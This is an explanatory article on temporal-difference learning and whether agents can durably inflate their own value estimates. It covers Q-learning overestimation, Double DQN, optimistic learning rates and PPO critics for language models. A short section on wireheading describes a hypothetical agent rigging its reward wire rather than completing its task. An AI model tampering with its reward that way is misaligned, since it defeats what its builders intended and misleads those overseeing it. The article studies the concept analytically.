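# Temporal-difference learning and whether an agent can durably inflate its own value estimates

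## What is a value estimate, and what would it mean for an agent to inflate its own?

Temporal-difference (TD) learning is a way of learning to predict in which each prediction moves toward the one that comes after it. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent (a program, a robot or, in some models, an animal) tries actions, receives numerical scores for the results, and changes its behaviour to get higher scores. Many such agents keep a running prediction of how much they will score from their current situation. TD learning trains these predictions partly on one another, so a prediction that is too high can pass some of its error to others. This raises the question of whether an agent could push its own predictions above anything its experience supports and keep them there.

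### Reward, return and value

The reward is the number the agent receives at each step. Sutton and Barto (2018), in the foundational textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, liken reward to pleasure and pain and place its source in the agent's environment, a term they use broadly. For an agent whose only job is to monitor a robot's battery charge, the environment includes the rest of the robot. Reward may therefore come from a circuit a few centimetres from the learner, as long as the learner's own predictions do not set it.

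A single reward is a poor guide to action because a step that earns no reward may lead to large rewards later. Agents therefore use the return, which is the discounted sum of the rewards that actually follow a state (the situation the agent is in). Discounting multiplies a reward that comes one step later by γ (a number between 0 and 1), a reward two steps later by γ², and so on. This keeps the sum finite even if the agent never stops. If no reward exceeds 1, no return can exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9.

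For example, an agent starts in the first room of a three-room corridor, moves forward one room per step, and leaves by a door in the third. Leaving gives a reward of 1 and ends the walk, and every other step gives a reward of 0. With γ = 0.9, the return is 1 from the third room, 0.9 from the second, and 0.81 from the first.

These three numbers are also the true values of the rooms. The true value of a state is the expected return from it, given how the agent behaves. Nothing in the corridor is random, so the expected return equals the actual return. When outcomes or the agent's choices are random, the true value averages the return over that randomness. An agent's policy, written π, is its rule for choosing actions. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, write the true value of state s as V^π(s) to show that it depends on the policy. If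 the agent sometimes turned back halfway, the true values of the same three rooms would be lower.

The value estimate, V(s), is the agent's learned prediction of the true value. The agent observes rewards but never true values, so it must keep re-estimating values from what it observes. Sutton and Barto point out that agents choose actions by value, not immediate reward, so an error in an estimate can change what the agent does. Much of this subject depends on distinguishing reward from value, and confusing them is the first practical pitfall that Bista (2026) lists for newcomers in *Reinforcement Learning*.

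### Learning a guess from a guess

The obvious way to learn a value is to wait until the walk ends, add up the discounted rewards, and move the estimate for each room part of the way toward the total. Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, explained the alternative, TD learning, using a weather forecaster who predicts each day whether it will rain on Saturday. Suppose the forecast is 50% on Monday and 75% on Tuesday. A TD learner raises its forecast for days like Monday as soon as Tuesday's forecast is in, whereas a conventional learner waits until Saturday to change anything. Arthur Samuel's checkers program had used a version of this idea in 1959, and Witten had proposed one for discounted sums in 1977. Sutton studied the method separately from the larger systems around it and proved the first results about when its predictions end up correct.

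The simplest form is TD(0). After the agent moves from state s to state s′ and receives reward r, it makes this change:

V(s) ← V(s) + αδ, where δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The arrow means "replace the old number with". V(s) is the estimate for the state the agent has just left, and V(s′) is the estimate for the state it has just entered, or 0 if the walk is over. γ is the discount factor from before. The sum r + γV(s′) is the target, and the TD error δ, which neuroscientists call the reward prediction error, is the target minus V(s). The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of δ added to the estimate.

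In the corridor, the effect of the reward spreads back one room per walk. With α = 0.5 and every estimate starting at 0, the first walk changes only the third room's estimate, which rises to 0.5 when the agent leaves that room. On the second walk, the second room's estimate rises to 0.225, because the third room's was already 0.5, and the third room's then rises to 0.75. The first room's estimate stays at 0 until the third walk, when it rises to about 0.10.

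The target consisted of reward alone only in the third room. In the other two, the reward was 0, so the agent learned only from its own estimate of the next room's value. Training an estimate on a target that contains another of the agent's own estimates is called bootstrapping.

Learning from an estimate can work better than learning from the actual result. Sutton illustrates this with a board game. A player reaches a position never seen before, which leads to a position that long experience has shown to lose 90% of the time, and then wins anyway. The win was luck, so a learner that waits for the result wrongly rates the new position as good, while a TD learner correctly rates it as bad. Sutton also ran a small experiment on a random walk through five states, with 100 training sets of ten walks each. When he presented each set repeatedly until the estimates settled, TD(0) came closest to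 the true probabilities and the method that waits for the outcome came last. With a single pass, a blend of the two methods did best, and waiting for the outcome still came last.

The board-game argument has a premise, which Sutton acknowledges: it takes for granted that the learner already has the bad position right. Without that premise the same mechanism spreads error. Suppose that in the corridor the second room's estimate stands at 1.9 instead of 0.9, while the other two are correct. The agent steps from the first room into the second. The TD error is 0.9 × 1.9 − 0.81 = 0.9, and with α = 0.5 the first room's estimate goes from 0.81 to 1.26. No reward arrived and the estimate was correct beforehand; now it is too high by 0.45. (For a learner that keeps a separate number for every state, goes on sampling all of them and suitably tunes its learning rate, Chen and colleagues prove that such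 errors shrink.)

Agents usually have to choose actions as well as predict returns. Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in 1989, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s, and trains it on the reward plus the discounted value of the highest estimate among the next actions. Q estimates the return under the best possible behaviour, so that return is the true value against which to compare a Q-learner's estimates. Other agents have an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates value and uses its estimates to train the actor. If things look better after an action than the critic predicted, the actor becomes more likely to choose that action. Both designs are still widely used with neural networks. Bista covers DQN, the neural-network form of Q-learning, and the actor–critic methods PPO and SAC among the main families of current practice.

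A table with a separate entry for each state works for three rooms but not for chess positions or camera images, so larger systems use function approximation, such as a neural network, to compute the estimates for many states from shared parameters. Changing one estimate then changes others. For example, a corridor learner might have a single adjustable weight, which it multiplies by 0.81, 0.9 and 1 to get its estimates for the three rooms. When the weight is 1, all three estimates are correct. If something in the second room raises the weight to 2, all three estimates double, including the third room's, which would have stayed correct in a table.

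### Inflation, and when it counts as durable

Inflation is the amount by which the value estimate exceeds the true value, V(s) − V^π(s). Chen and colleagues track the same difference as the learner's error, which can also be negative.

A high estimate is not necessarily inflated. If an agent finds a better route, its estimates and its true values rise together. Estimates can also become inflated without the agent doing anything. If someone bricks up the door in the third room, the true values immediately fall to 0 while the estimates stay the same. Where no reward exceeds 1 and γ is 0.9, any estimate above the ceiling of 10 is too high. This test is crude, but it requires no knowledge of the agent's behaviour.

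Inflation is durable only if the estimate stays too high on average while the agent continues to learn. Suppose the third room's estimate is too high by 1. With a learning rate of 0.01, each exit through the door removes 1% of the excess, and half of it is gone after 69 walks. With a learning rate of 0.0001, the same halving takes nearly 7,000 walks. The second agent's inflation lasts a hundred times as long, but it isn't durable because it is still fading. Inflation that persists because the agent has stopped learning doesn't count either, since any learner that stops keeps whatever errors it had. Nor does a temporarily high estimate. Sutton notes that with a fixed learning rate the estimates never quite settle and keep varying around their average with the latest experience, so some of them will be above the true value at any moment.

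An inflated estimate lasts only if no update reaches that state, or if the updates that do reach it don't push the estimate down on average. In the third room, the TD error is 1 − V, which is negative whenever the estimate exceeds 1, so an ordinary TD learner that keeps walking cannot keep that estimate inflated. It can keep the second room's estimate inflated for as long as the third room's is also too high.

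An agent might inflate its own value estimates in three ways. First, its learning rule may be biased upward, so that even accurate data produce estimates above the true values. Q-learning may have this problem because it always takes the largest of several uncertain estimates. The other two ways can occur even if the rule is sound. The agent may avoid places where rewards would fall short of its estimates, and so collect little data that would lower them. Or, if it trains partly on imagined experience, it may imagine rewards that don't exist.

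The third possibility is that the agent tries to raise its value estimate, which is what most people would understand by an agent inflating its own estimates. This requires much more machinery than the other two, because the agent has to represent the estimate as something it can act on and prefer it to be high. TD(0) is one line of arithmetic and does neither, and it is disputed whether a planning agent would have any reason to do either. Since the other two routes involve no aim, inflation alone is not evidence that the system was aiming for it.

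### Tampering with reward is a different act

Wireheading, a term often used in discussions of agents that cheat their own scoring, means obtaining a signal meant to track success without succeeding. The term can cover two acts with opposite effects on a value estimate.

Suppose the agent, while in the first room, finds the wire that carries its reward and rigs it to deliver a 1 at every step for as long as the agent stays there. This is reward tampering, and the agent has failed to do what its builders wanted, which was to walk out through the door. But true value is defined by the rewards the agent receives, so the true value of the first room is now 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ..., which comes to 10. A TD learner's estimate climbs toward 10, and when it gets there it is correct, with zero inflation, and every further step confirms it.

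Now suppose the agent leaves the wire alone and writes a 10 into its own entry for the first room. It then moves to a room with an estimate of 0.9 and receives no reward. The TD error is 0.81 − 10 = −9.19, so with α = 0.5 a single update lowers the entry from 10 to about 5.4. Tampering with reward changes the data the learner trains on, whereas inflating a value estimate changes only a prediction, which can be corrected by later reward. So catching an agent seizing its reward channel is not evidence that agents can keep their value estimates above what reward supports.

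Reward can contradict a prediction, but it won't always do so. If the three rooms had estimates of 8.1, 9 and 10 instead of 0.81, 0.9 and 1, the estimates would be just as consistent with one another, and the TD error in the first two rooms would still be zero. The two sets differ only in how well they match the reward at the door, so an agent that never went through the door could keep the higher set indefinitely.

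Samuel's checkers program came close to this. As Sutton recounts, it adjusted the evaluation of each position toward the evaluation of the next, but never adjusted the evaluation of the final position to match a win or a loss. A function that gave every position the same score would have satisfied this procedure perfectly. Samuel knew this and added a fixed term for the difference in pieces, which made useless evaluations less likely but didn't rule them out, since the adjustable terms could cancel it. The program sometimes got worse during long sessions of self-play, and he found that resetting its largest weight to zero made it improve again. He thought this moved the program out of a local optimum. Sutton suggests that it may instead have moved the program away from evaluations that changed little from move to move and had little to do with winning. Neither explanation has been tested,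 and the program did eventually play at the level of strong human players even though it never adjusted its final evaluations to match results. Still, estimates can easily agree with each other without being accurate, and TD learning by itself requires little more than that agreement. Whether an agent can keep its own estimates too high depends on what contradicts them and how often.

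## How do arriving rewards correct an estimate that is too high?

In the corridor, the reward at the door directly affects only the third room's estimate. A short derivation shows that this is still enough to remove any inflation from all three rooms' estimates if the agent has a fixed policy and a separate table entry for each state.

### What one update does to an error

Let P(s, s′) be the probability that the agent, following its policy, moves from state s to state s′. The true values obey the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

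V^π(s) = r(s) + γ Σ P(s, s′)V^π(s′)

Here r(s) is the average reward on leaving s, and the sum runs over the possible next states, with the end of a walk counting as 0. On average, a TD update turns V(s) into (1 − α)V(s) + α[r(s) + γ Σ P(s, s′)V(s′)]. Write e(s) for the error V(s) − V^π(s), which is the inflation when it is positive. Subtracting the true value from both sides cancels the reward and leaves

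e(s) ← (1 − α)e(s) + αγ Σ P(s, s′)e(s′)

For all the states at once, with e as the list of errors, P as the table of probabilities and I as the identity matrix (which leaves a list unchanged), this becomes

e ← (I − α(I − γP))e

Each new error is therefore a blend of the state's old error and the discounted average error of the states that follow it. Let M be the largest absolute error in any state. An average of errors cannot exceed M in size, so no new error can exceed (1 − α)M + αγM, which equals (1 − α(1 − γ))M. If the agent updates every state, the largest error falls to at most 1 − α(1 − γ) times its old size. With α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, that factor is 0.95.

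The factor describes the worst case, a state that leads back to itself. Suppose a room gives a reward of 0.1 per step and the agent never leaves. With γ = 0.9, the room's true value is 1. An estimate of 5 loses 5% of its excess at each update, so half the excess is gone after 14 updates. With γ = 0.99, each update removes only 0.5% of any excess, and halving it takes about 138 updates.

The recursion describes the average update, but each real update depends on which next state the agent happens to reach. Chen and colleagues add a term to the recursion for this randomness, which averages zero and so scatters the estimates without pushing them upward. They show that, under suitable learning rates, the contribution of the starting error falls at least as fast as 1/T² after T rounds of updates to every state, and nearly all the remaining error is sampling noise. An agent that starts with badly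 inflated estimates therefore ends up about as accurate as one that starts with good ones.

Q-learning shrinks errors in the same way. Its target contains the highest of several estimates, and this maximum cannot change by more than the estimate that changes most. The expected update therefore still brings any two sets of estimates closer together.

### Why an error cannot sustain itself

The average update leaves an error e unchanged only if e = γPe, meaning that each state's error equals the discounted average error of the states after it. Again let M be the size of the largest error. The right-hand side can't exceed γM in size, so M ≤ γM, and since γ is less than 1, M must be 0. The average update therefore changes any bounded error that isn't zero everywhere. Errors in a finite table are always bounded because a finite table has a largest entry.

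If errors could grow without limit, an error of 1 in one state could survive, provided the next state's error were 1/γ, the one after that 1/γ², and so on. With γ = 0.9, each error must be about 11% larger than the last, and after 22 steps it would be ten times the original. An endless corridor of states with estimates that kept rising this way would satisfy the equation. But Chen and colleagues prove that if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the starting estimates lie between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), TD learning never takes an estimate outside the latter range. Under those conditions, ordinary bootstrapping cannot build such a series.

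The inflated but consistent estimates from the end of the previous section, 8.1, 9 and 10, fit this pattern. Their errors are 7.29, 8.1 and 9, each 1/0.9 times the one before. The pattern would continue only if the estimate beyond the door had an error of 10. But that estimate is fixed at 0, so the TD error when the agent leaves is 1 − 10 = −9.

The same equation appears in the economic theory of rational price bubbles. If a share is worth its next dividend plus its next price, discounted for interest, then the equation still holds when a bubble is added to the price, as long as traders expect the bubble to grow at the rate of interest. Each buyer can pay too much and still expect a fair profit from selling to the next buyer. A bond with a fixed repayment date cannot carry such a bubble, because on that date it is worth exactly what the borrower repays, and traders can work out earlier prices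 from that value. The door corresponds to the repayment date. The comparison does not extend to resale, because a trader who sells at an inflated price collects real money, whereas an inflated estimate adds nothing to the agent's return.

### The correction starts at the reward and moves backward

Suppose every estimate in the corridor starts at 5, with α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, and the agent updates each room's estimate as it leaves. On the first walk, the target for each of the first two rooms is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so their estimates fall to 4.75. The target for the third room is the reward of 1, so its estimate falls to 3.

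| Walks completed | First room | Second room | Third room |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 4.75 | 4.75 | 3 |
| 2 | 4.5125 | 3.725 | 2 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 1.59 | 1.125 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| True value | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1 |

The third room's excess halves on every walk. The second room's estimate starts to fall quickly on the second walk, once the third room's estimate has dropped to 3. The first room's estimate starts to fall quickly on the third walk, when it drops to about 3.93. After ten walks, the largest excess has fallen from 4.19 to 0.18. At the worst-case factor of 0.95 per walk, it could still have been about 2.5. Correction is much faster here because every walk ends at a known reward, so no error can circulate.

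On the first walk, the estimates for the first two rooms dropped slightly to 4.75 because of discounting (0.9 × 5 is less than 5), not the door. Starting from the consistent estimates of 8.1, 9 and 10 removes this effect, so any change comes from the door. The first walk then lowers only the third room's estimate, to 5.5. The second walk lowers the second room's to about 6.98. The first room's estimate stays at 8.1 until the third walk, which lowers it to about 7.19. In a corridor of 100 rooms with estimates inflated in this way, the first room's estimate would stay fully inflated for 99 walks.

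### What the convergence theorems require

Watkins and Dayan proved in 1992 that Q-learning's estimates converge to the true values with probability 1, and Tsitsiklis gave a more general proof in 1994. Both proofs assume that the estimates are stored in a table, and they do not carry over to neural networks. They also require the agent to keep trying every action in every state indefinitely, because an entry that the agent stops updating keeps its error.

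The remaining condition is that each entry's learning rates, or step sizes, add up to infinity over successive visits, while their squares add up to a finite number. The third room, where the reward is always 1, shows why the rates must add up to infinity. If the estimate starts at 5 and the learning rate on visit n is 1/(n + 1), the excess after n visits is 4/(n + 1), which goes to zero. If the learning rate is 1/(n + 1)² instead, the rates add up to less than 1, and the estimate settles at 3. It stays too high even though the agent visits the room forever, because the learning rate shrinks too quickly for later rewards to remove the remaining excess.

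The noise in the estimate shrinks to zero if the squared learning rates have a finite sum. A constant learning rate violates this condition, but for a fixed policy, repeated updates still bring the average error to zero.

These theorems guarantee that the estimate is eventually corrected, but not how soon. Chen and colleagues show how long correction takes for TD learning when the agent can sample every state in each round. The number of rounds needed to bring every estimate within ε of its true value grows in proportion to 1/((1 − γ)³ε²), apart from logarithmic factors. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies this by 1,000. An agent that looks far ahead can therefore keep an inflated estimate for a very long time, even though the estimate will eventually be corrected.

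### Traces, full returns and delay

Training every room on its full return corrects the estimates faster. If every estimate starts at 5, a single walk lowers the three to 2.905, 2.95 and 3, compared with 4.75, 4.75 and 3 under TD(0). The targets contain no estimates, so an inflated estimate for one room can't slow the correction of another. The drawback, as in Sutton's board game, is that where outcomes vary, it takes more walks to average out luck.

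Sutton's method TD(λ) blends the two kinds of learning by using eligibility traces. Each state the agent visits gets a trace, a number that starts at 1 and is multiplied by γλ at every later step, where λ is a setting between 0 and 1. When a TD error δ occurs, the learner changes every estimate by αδ times that state's trace. With λ = 0.5, the traces when the agent leaves the corridor are about 0.20 for the first room, 0.45 for the second and 1 for the third. The TD error of −4 at the door therefore lowers all three estimates, which after one walk are about 4.23, 3.85 and 3, in the same order. Setting λ to 0 gives TD(0), and in this example setting it to 1 gives the full return.

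*To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) gives an equivalent description of the same blend for modern actor–critic training. The learner could look one step ahead and then rely on its estimate, or look two steps ahead first, and so on up to the full return. λ determines how much weight each option gets. With a fixed λ below 1, the weight on the full return shrinks geometrically as the distance to the end grows. Far from the reward, nearly all of the target therefore consists of the learner's own estimates, so delay slows correction even with traces.

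### Critics in language-model training

Language-model training has some of the longest stretches without reward in current practice. The model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, often over thousands of tokens, and an automatic checker gives a reward only at the end. In PPO, a critic estimates after every token how well the answer will turn out. Developers usually set γ to 1, so discounting does not shrink an error, and the correction has to come from the reward at the end. The actor learns from the advantage, a weighted sum of the TD errors from each token onward, with weights 1, λ, λ² and so on.

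*What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue et al., 2025) investigates why PPO failed on long mathematical reasoning, where the model's answers became much shorter and its accuracy fell. The paper traces this partly to the critic's initialisation. Developers commonly initialise the critic from a reward model, which has learned to score finished answers and gives lower scores to less complete text. The critic's estimates for early tokens were therefore too low rather than inflated. The estimates rose as the answer grew, and each rise produced a positive TD error that no reward had justified. Early tokens received the most credit from these errors, which pushed the actor toward short answers. Even a temporary error in the critic can do damage, because the actor learns from it before it is corrected.

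Yuan and colleagues also blamed the way the reward fades with distance from the end. With the usual λ of 0.95, a token 100 steps before the end receives about 0.6% of the final reward in its training target, and a token 1,000 steps before the end receives about 5 × 10⁻²³. The critic's own later estimates make up the rest, so for most of a long answer the critic trained almost entirely on its own estimates, and a correction took many updates to spread back from the end.

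The remedy, VC-PPO, has two parts. Before the main training, it holds the policy fixed and trains the critic on full returns. During the main training, it sets λ to 1 for the critic and keeps it below 1 for the actor, whose training suffers more from noise. On problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), ordinary PPO scored 5.6% and VC-PPO scored 41.9% with the same length limit. A version without separate λ settings scored 29.4%. That result is hard to interpret because the paper reports the same AIME score for a run in which the actor and the critic both used λ = 1. If these are the same run, the 12.5-point gap measures the harm from noise in the actor's training and is little evidence about the fading of reward in the critic's.

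Later work has kept the main parts of this remedy. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, pretrain the critic on more data, train it with λ = 1 and update it twice per actor update. They report using the method to train GLM-5.2, a 750-billion-parameter open model. *S3AC* (2026) also trains the critic on full returns and gives it a learning rate five times the actor's. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) uses a critic that writes out its reasoning before giving an estimate, and pretrains it on actual returns. When λ is 1, the critic's targets contain none of its own estimates, so inflation can no longer spread from one token to another through bootstrapping.

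For the actor, Hou and colleagues and *S3AC* both set λ higher for longer answers. Wei and colleagues calculate that the full return then keeps a weight of about 0.14 or 0.51, depending on one setting, even at the first token of a long answer. A fixed λ would reduce that weight almost to zero.

*Li2SAO* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how quickly outcomes correct a critic that starts without pretraining. It used explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect critic, 0 for one that gives every state the same estimate, and negative for one that does worse than that. After ten training steps, explained variance was about −3 on mathematics and −5 on tasks that used a Python interpreter. It reached 0 at around step 30 on mathematics and step 36 on the Python tasks. The actor had been learning from the critic since step 10, and its accuracy on the Python tasks lagged from the start. This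 fits the finding in *EVPO* (2026) that the sign of explained variance predicts whether a critic helps or hurts training.

Explained variance measures how much the critic's errors vary, so adding 10 to every estimate would leave it unchanged. The critic's average squared error does reflect a uniform excess, and it fell in Bai and colleagues' runs. On mathematics, it went from about 0.9 at step 10 to below 0.4 by step 20.

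Correcting estimates with outcomes can also leave a systematic error. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Critic*, trained a critic for 800 steps on roughly 560,000 graded answers, and its explained variance rose from −32 to about 0.55. Among answers to the same problem with the same outcome, it still scored longer answers lower. They then froze the critic and used its raw score as the reward, and the model stopped reasoning because shorter answers received higher rewards. A version that adjusted the score for length and reduced it to pass or fail matched ordinary PPO, so the critic's scores were useful despite their bias.

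A critic can also misjudge values within a single answer. In *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) estimated true values by having the model finish the same partial answer many times and averaging the rewards. These values often changed sharply between neighbouring points, while the critic's estimates stayed nearly flat. After a mistake that ruins an answer, a flat estimate is too high. The paper attributes the flatness partly to giving every token in an answer the same target, the final reward, which penalises any variation among the estimates. That can't be the whole explanation, because with enough answers and a separate entry for each state, the targets would still average to the true value. The paper's other explanation is more persuasive. Neighbouring tokens share nearly all their preceding text, so the network processes them similarly and changes their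 estimates together. Training the critic at only a few widely spaced tokens per answer reduced its error by 36% at 30% of the way through the answer, 11% at 60% and 21% at 90%.

Many current methods avoid these problems by having no learned critic. The best known is GRPO, which has the model write several answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. This baseline is computed from rewards the model has received, so there is no value estimate to inflate. RLOO and DAPO also have no critic. Wei and colleagues say that open-source developers largely abandoned critics after DeepSeek-R1 showed strong reasoning with GRPO, though interest in critics has since revived.

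In their own comparison, across more than 1,200 training runs, neither PPO, which uses a critic, nor GRPO, which doesn't, was better everywhere. PPO usually did better when each update used few answers, because the critic reduced noise. Larger batches reduce noise without a critic, but they can't remove the bias that a critic's estimates introduce. In the mathematics runs, GRPO overtook the most heavily bootstrapped version of PPO at about 1,000 answers per update, but only matched the versions that relied less on the critic. On the longest version of HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, those versions were still ahead of GRPO at the largest batch size tested.

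## Can a learning rule be optimistic by construction?

Rewards correct an inflated estimate when the average update moves it toward the true value. Some learning rules move estimates toward a higher value instead. Q-learning does this because its target includes the highest of several uncertain estimates. Other rules change an estimate more after a good surprise than after a bad one, and some psychologists think people learn this way.

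### The highest of several guesses

Suppose a state offers ten actions, each with a true value of 0. The agent's estimate for each action has an independent random error, equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1. Each estimate is correct on average. But Q-learning uses the highest of the ten as the state's value, and the highest is above 0 unless all ten errors are negative, which happens about once in a thousand cases.

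Ten random points divide the interval from −1 to 1 into eleven gaps, each with an average length of 2/11. The highest point lies one gap below the top, so on average it is at 1 − 2/11 = 9/11, or about 0.82. For m actions, the average is (m − 1)/(m + 1), which is 1/3 for two actions and 0.98 for a hundred. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2016) gives the full proof.

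The same thing happens with other kinds of random error. The highest estimate is never lower than the estimate for the truly best action, and it is sometimes higher. So if the individual estimates are right on average, the average of the highest one can't be below the best action's true value. Zhu and Rigotti (2021), in *Self-correcting Q-Learning*, derive this from Jensen's inequality and point out that economists have studied the same effect in auctions. When several companies bid for an oil field, the one that most overestimates the field's value tends to win.

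The errors don't have to be independent either. Van Hasselt and colleagues prove that if the errors across m actions add up to zero and their average square is C, the highest estimate is too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)). With ten actions and the same average square as in the example (1/3), this minimum is 0.19. The excess is that small only when nine estimates are slightly too high and the tenth is far too low, so it is typically larger.

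Bootstrapping makes the problem worse. Suppose every action leads to another ten-action state of the same kind, and the errors never shrink. Each target then includes the next state's average inflation, e, plus 0.82 from taking the maximum, all multiplied by γ. The inflation settles where e = γ(e + 0.82). With γ = 0.9, e is about 7.4, and with γ = 0.99 it is about 81.

### From a known flaw to a standard repair

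Thrun and Schwartz analysed this bias in 1993. They showed that if the errors lie between −ε and ε, a Q-learning target can be too high by up to γε(m − 1)/(m + 1). They also gave an example in which the agent's policy was still suboptimal after unlimited learning. They attributed the bias to function approximation that was too inflexible to fit the true values. In 2010, van Hasselt argued that random outcomes could cause the same bias even when the values are stored in a table.

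The 2016 paper showed that neither condition is necessary. Van Hasselt and colleagues took ten actions with identical true values and fitted a separate curve to noise-free samples of each. The curves differed only because each action was sampled at different states. At almost every state, the highest of the ten curves was above the true value. More flexible curves passed through every sample but had larger errors between samples, which made the inflation worse.

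They then examined DQN, the neural-network form of Q-learning, on 49 Atari games. For each game, they compared the agent's average estimate with the discounted return its best policy actually obtained. DQN's estimates were too high in all 49 games. The games were deterministic, so random rewards could not have caused the error. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, scores fell as the estimates rose sharply.

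Inflated estimates don't always lead to bad choices. If every estimate is too high by the same amount, the agent still ranks its actions correctly. DQN also played Pong optimally despite slightly inflated estimates. Inflation does harm when it is uneven, because it can then make a worse action look better.

Double Q-learning, which van Hasselt proposed in 2010, keeps two sets of estimates and trains them on different experience. One set picks the action and the other supplies its value. In the ten-action example, the first set picks an action whose value it happens to overestimate, but the second set's error for that action still averages zero. The target therefore averages zero, which is the correct value.

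Double DQN gets part of this benefit from components that DQN already has. DQN computes its targets with an older copy of its network, which it refreshes every 10,000 steps. In Double DQN, the current network picks the action and the older copy evaluates it. The two networks share most of their training, so their errors are not independent.

Van Hasselt and colleagues changed only the target and kept the settings that earlier researchers had tuned for DQN. On a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester 100%, the median score over the 49 games rose from 93.5% to 114.7%. When play began from positions in human games, the median rose from 47.5% to 88.4%, and further tuning raised it to 116.7%. The estimates were also much closer to the true values. Scores fell in some games, including Centipede, which dropped from 63% to 21%. But because the two agents differed only in their targets,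 the overall gain is good evidence that the maximum had been harming DQN's play.

Double Q-learning has the opposite bias, toward underestimation. Suppose two actions have true values of 1 and 0, and noise makes the first set of estimates pick the worse one a fifth of the time. The second set then values the chosen action at 0.8 on average, although the better action is worth 1. Zhu and Rigotti try to balance the two biases by using the change between successive versions of a single set of estimates to decide which action to evaluate. The right setting can remove the bias completely, but nobody knows it in advance.

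Many current actor–critic agents use a blunter method, which TD3 introduced in 2018. SAC, for example, usually trains two critics and puts the lower estimate into the target. It needs this kind of protection because its actor learns to prefer actions the critic rates highly, which has much the same effect as taking an explicit maximum. Using the lower of two noisy estimates tends to underestimate values, but designers accept some underestimation in exchange for less inflation. The usual PPO critic for language models takes no maximum over actions, so this particular bias doesn't enter its training targets.

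### Why the bias fades in a table

The inflation from taking a maximum is proportional to the size of the errors. If the errors in the ten-action example were between −0.1 and 0.1, the highest estimate would average 0.08 instead of 0.82. In a table with suitably shrinking learning rates, the noise in every entry goes to zero, and so does the inflation. When each estimate is a plain average of independent outcomes, a hundred times as much data makes both ten times smaller. Q-learning can therefore overestimate values throughout training and still converge to the true ones.

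A constant learning rate keeps the estimates noisy. Suppose each of the ten actions ends the walk with a random reward with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the agent keeps trying all ten equally often. With a learning rate of 0.1, each estimate keeps varying around 0, and the highest of the ten is about 0.35 on average. With a learning rate of 0.01, it is about 0.11. Each of the ten estimates is right on average, but the action that leads into this state learns from the highest one, so its estimate stays inflated however long the agent learns, unless the learning rate is reduced toward zero.

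With a neural network, even shrinking learning rates may not be enough, because some errors come from the network's inability to fit every state at once. DQN's estimates were still too high after 200 million frames of play. That is a long time, although a finite run can't show whether they would eventually have come down. (Designers sometimes raise estimates deliberately to make an agent explore, but inflation from the maximum appears only after updating and has no connection to what the agent most needs to explore.)

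### Learning more from good surprises

The second optimistic rule has two learning rates. The learner adds α₊δ to its estimate when the TD error δ is positive and α₋δ when δ is negative. In an optimistic learner, α₊ is larger than α₋.

Suppose an action pays 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and nothing follows it. Its true value is p. When the action pays, the estimate V rises by α₊(1 − V), and when it doesn't, V falls by α₋V. The estimate stops moving on average when the expected rise equals the expected fall:

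pα₊(1 − V) = (1 − p)α₋V

Solving for V gives the resting point:

V = α₊p / (α₊p + α₋(1 − p))

With p = 0.5, α₊ = 0.3 and α₋ = 0.1, the equilibrium estimate is 0.15/0.20 = 0.75. When the estimate is at the true value of 0.5, a win raises it by 0.15 and a loss lowers it by only 0.05, so it tends to rise. At 0.75, a win raises it by 0.075 and a loss lowers it by the same amount. Wins and losses are equally common, so on average the estimate stays there, 0.25 above the true value.

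Unlimited feedback doesn't remove this inflation. In the example, the average distance from the resting point shrinks by 20% per trial, whether the estimate started too high or too low, so an estimate of 1 falls only to 0.75. Reducing both learning rates by the same factor doesn't help either, because the resting point depends only on their ratio. With rates of 0.03 and 0.01, the estimate approaches 0.75 more slowly and then varies less around it. More data can reduce the noise in the estimates that Q-learning's maximum turns into inflation, but it can't reduce the randomness in the outcomes that unequal learning rates turn into inflation.

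The inflation disappears when the outcome is certain, as this table for α₊ = 0.3 and α₋ = 0.1 shows.

| Chance of reward (true value) | Resting point | Inflation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 0.2 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.92 | 0.12 |
| 0.9 | 0.96 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the corridor, where the door always pays 1, unequal rates would only slow the correction: an inflated estimate for the third room would lose 10% of its excess on each visit instead of 30%. Here the rule also can't hold an estimate above the best possible outcome, because no good surprises would remain to push it back up. (Some models of addiction have a different cause of overvaluation, in which a drug directly produces a positive prediction error that learning can't cancel.)

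Inflation can still spread through bootstrapping. If the corridor's door paid 1 only half the time, the third room's estimate would settle around 0.75 instead of 0.5. The second room's estimate would then settle slightly above 0.675 (0.9 × 0.75), although its true value is 0.45.

### Evidence that people learn this way

Psychologists usually study this by having people choose repeatedly between symbols that give rewards with different probabilities. They can't observe a person's value estimates directly, so they look for the learning rates that make the person's choices most probable under a model. The conclusion therefore depends on what else the model includes.

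*Behavioural and neural characterization of optimistic reinforcement learning* (Lefebvre, Lebreton and colleagues, 2017) found that people in a simple task of this kind learned more from better-than-expected outcomes than from worse-than-expected ones. The pattern appeared whether the worst outcome was no reward or a loss. In brain imaging, people with a stronger asymmetry showed stronger prediction-error signals in the reward circuitry. These results suggested that optimism might arise from basic reward learning, without reasoning about one's own future.

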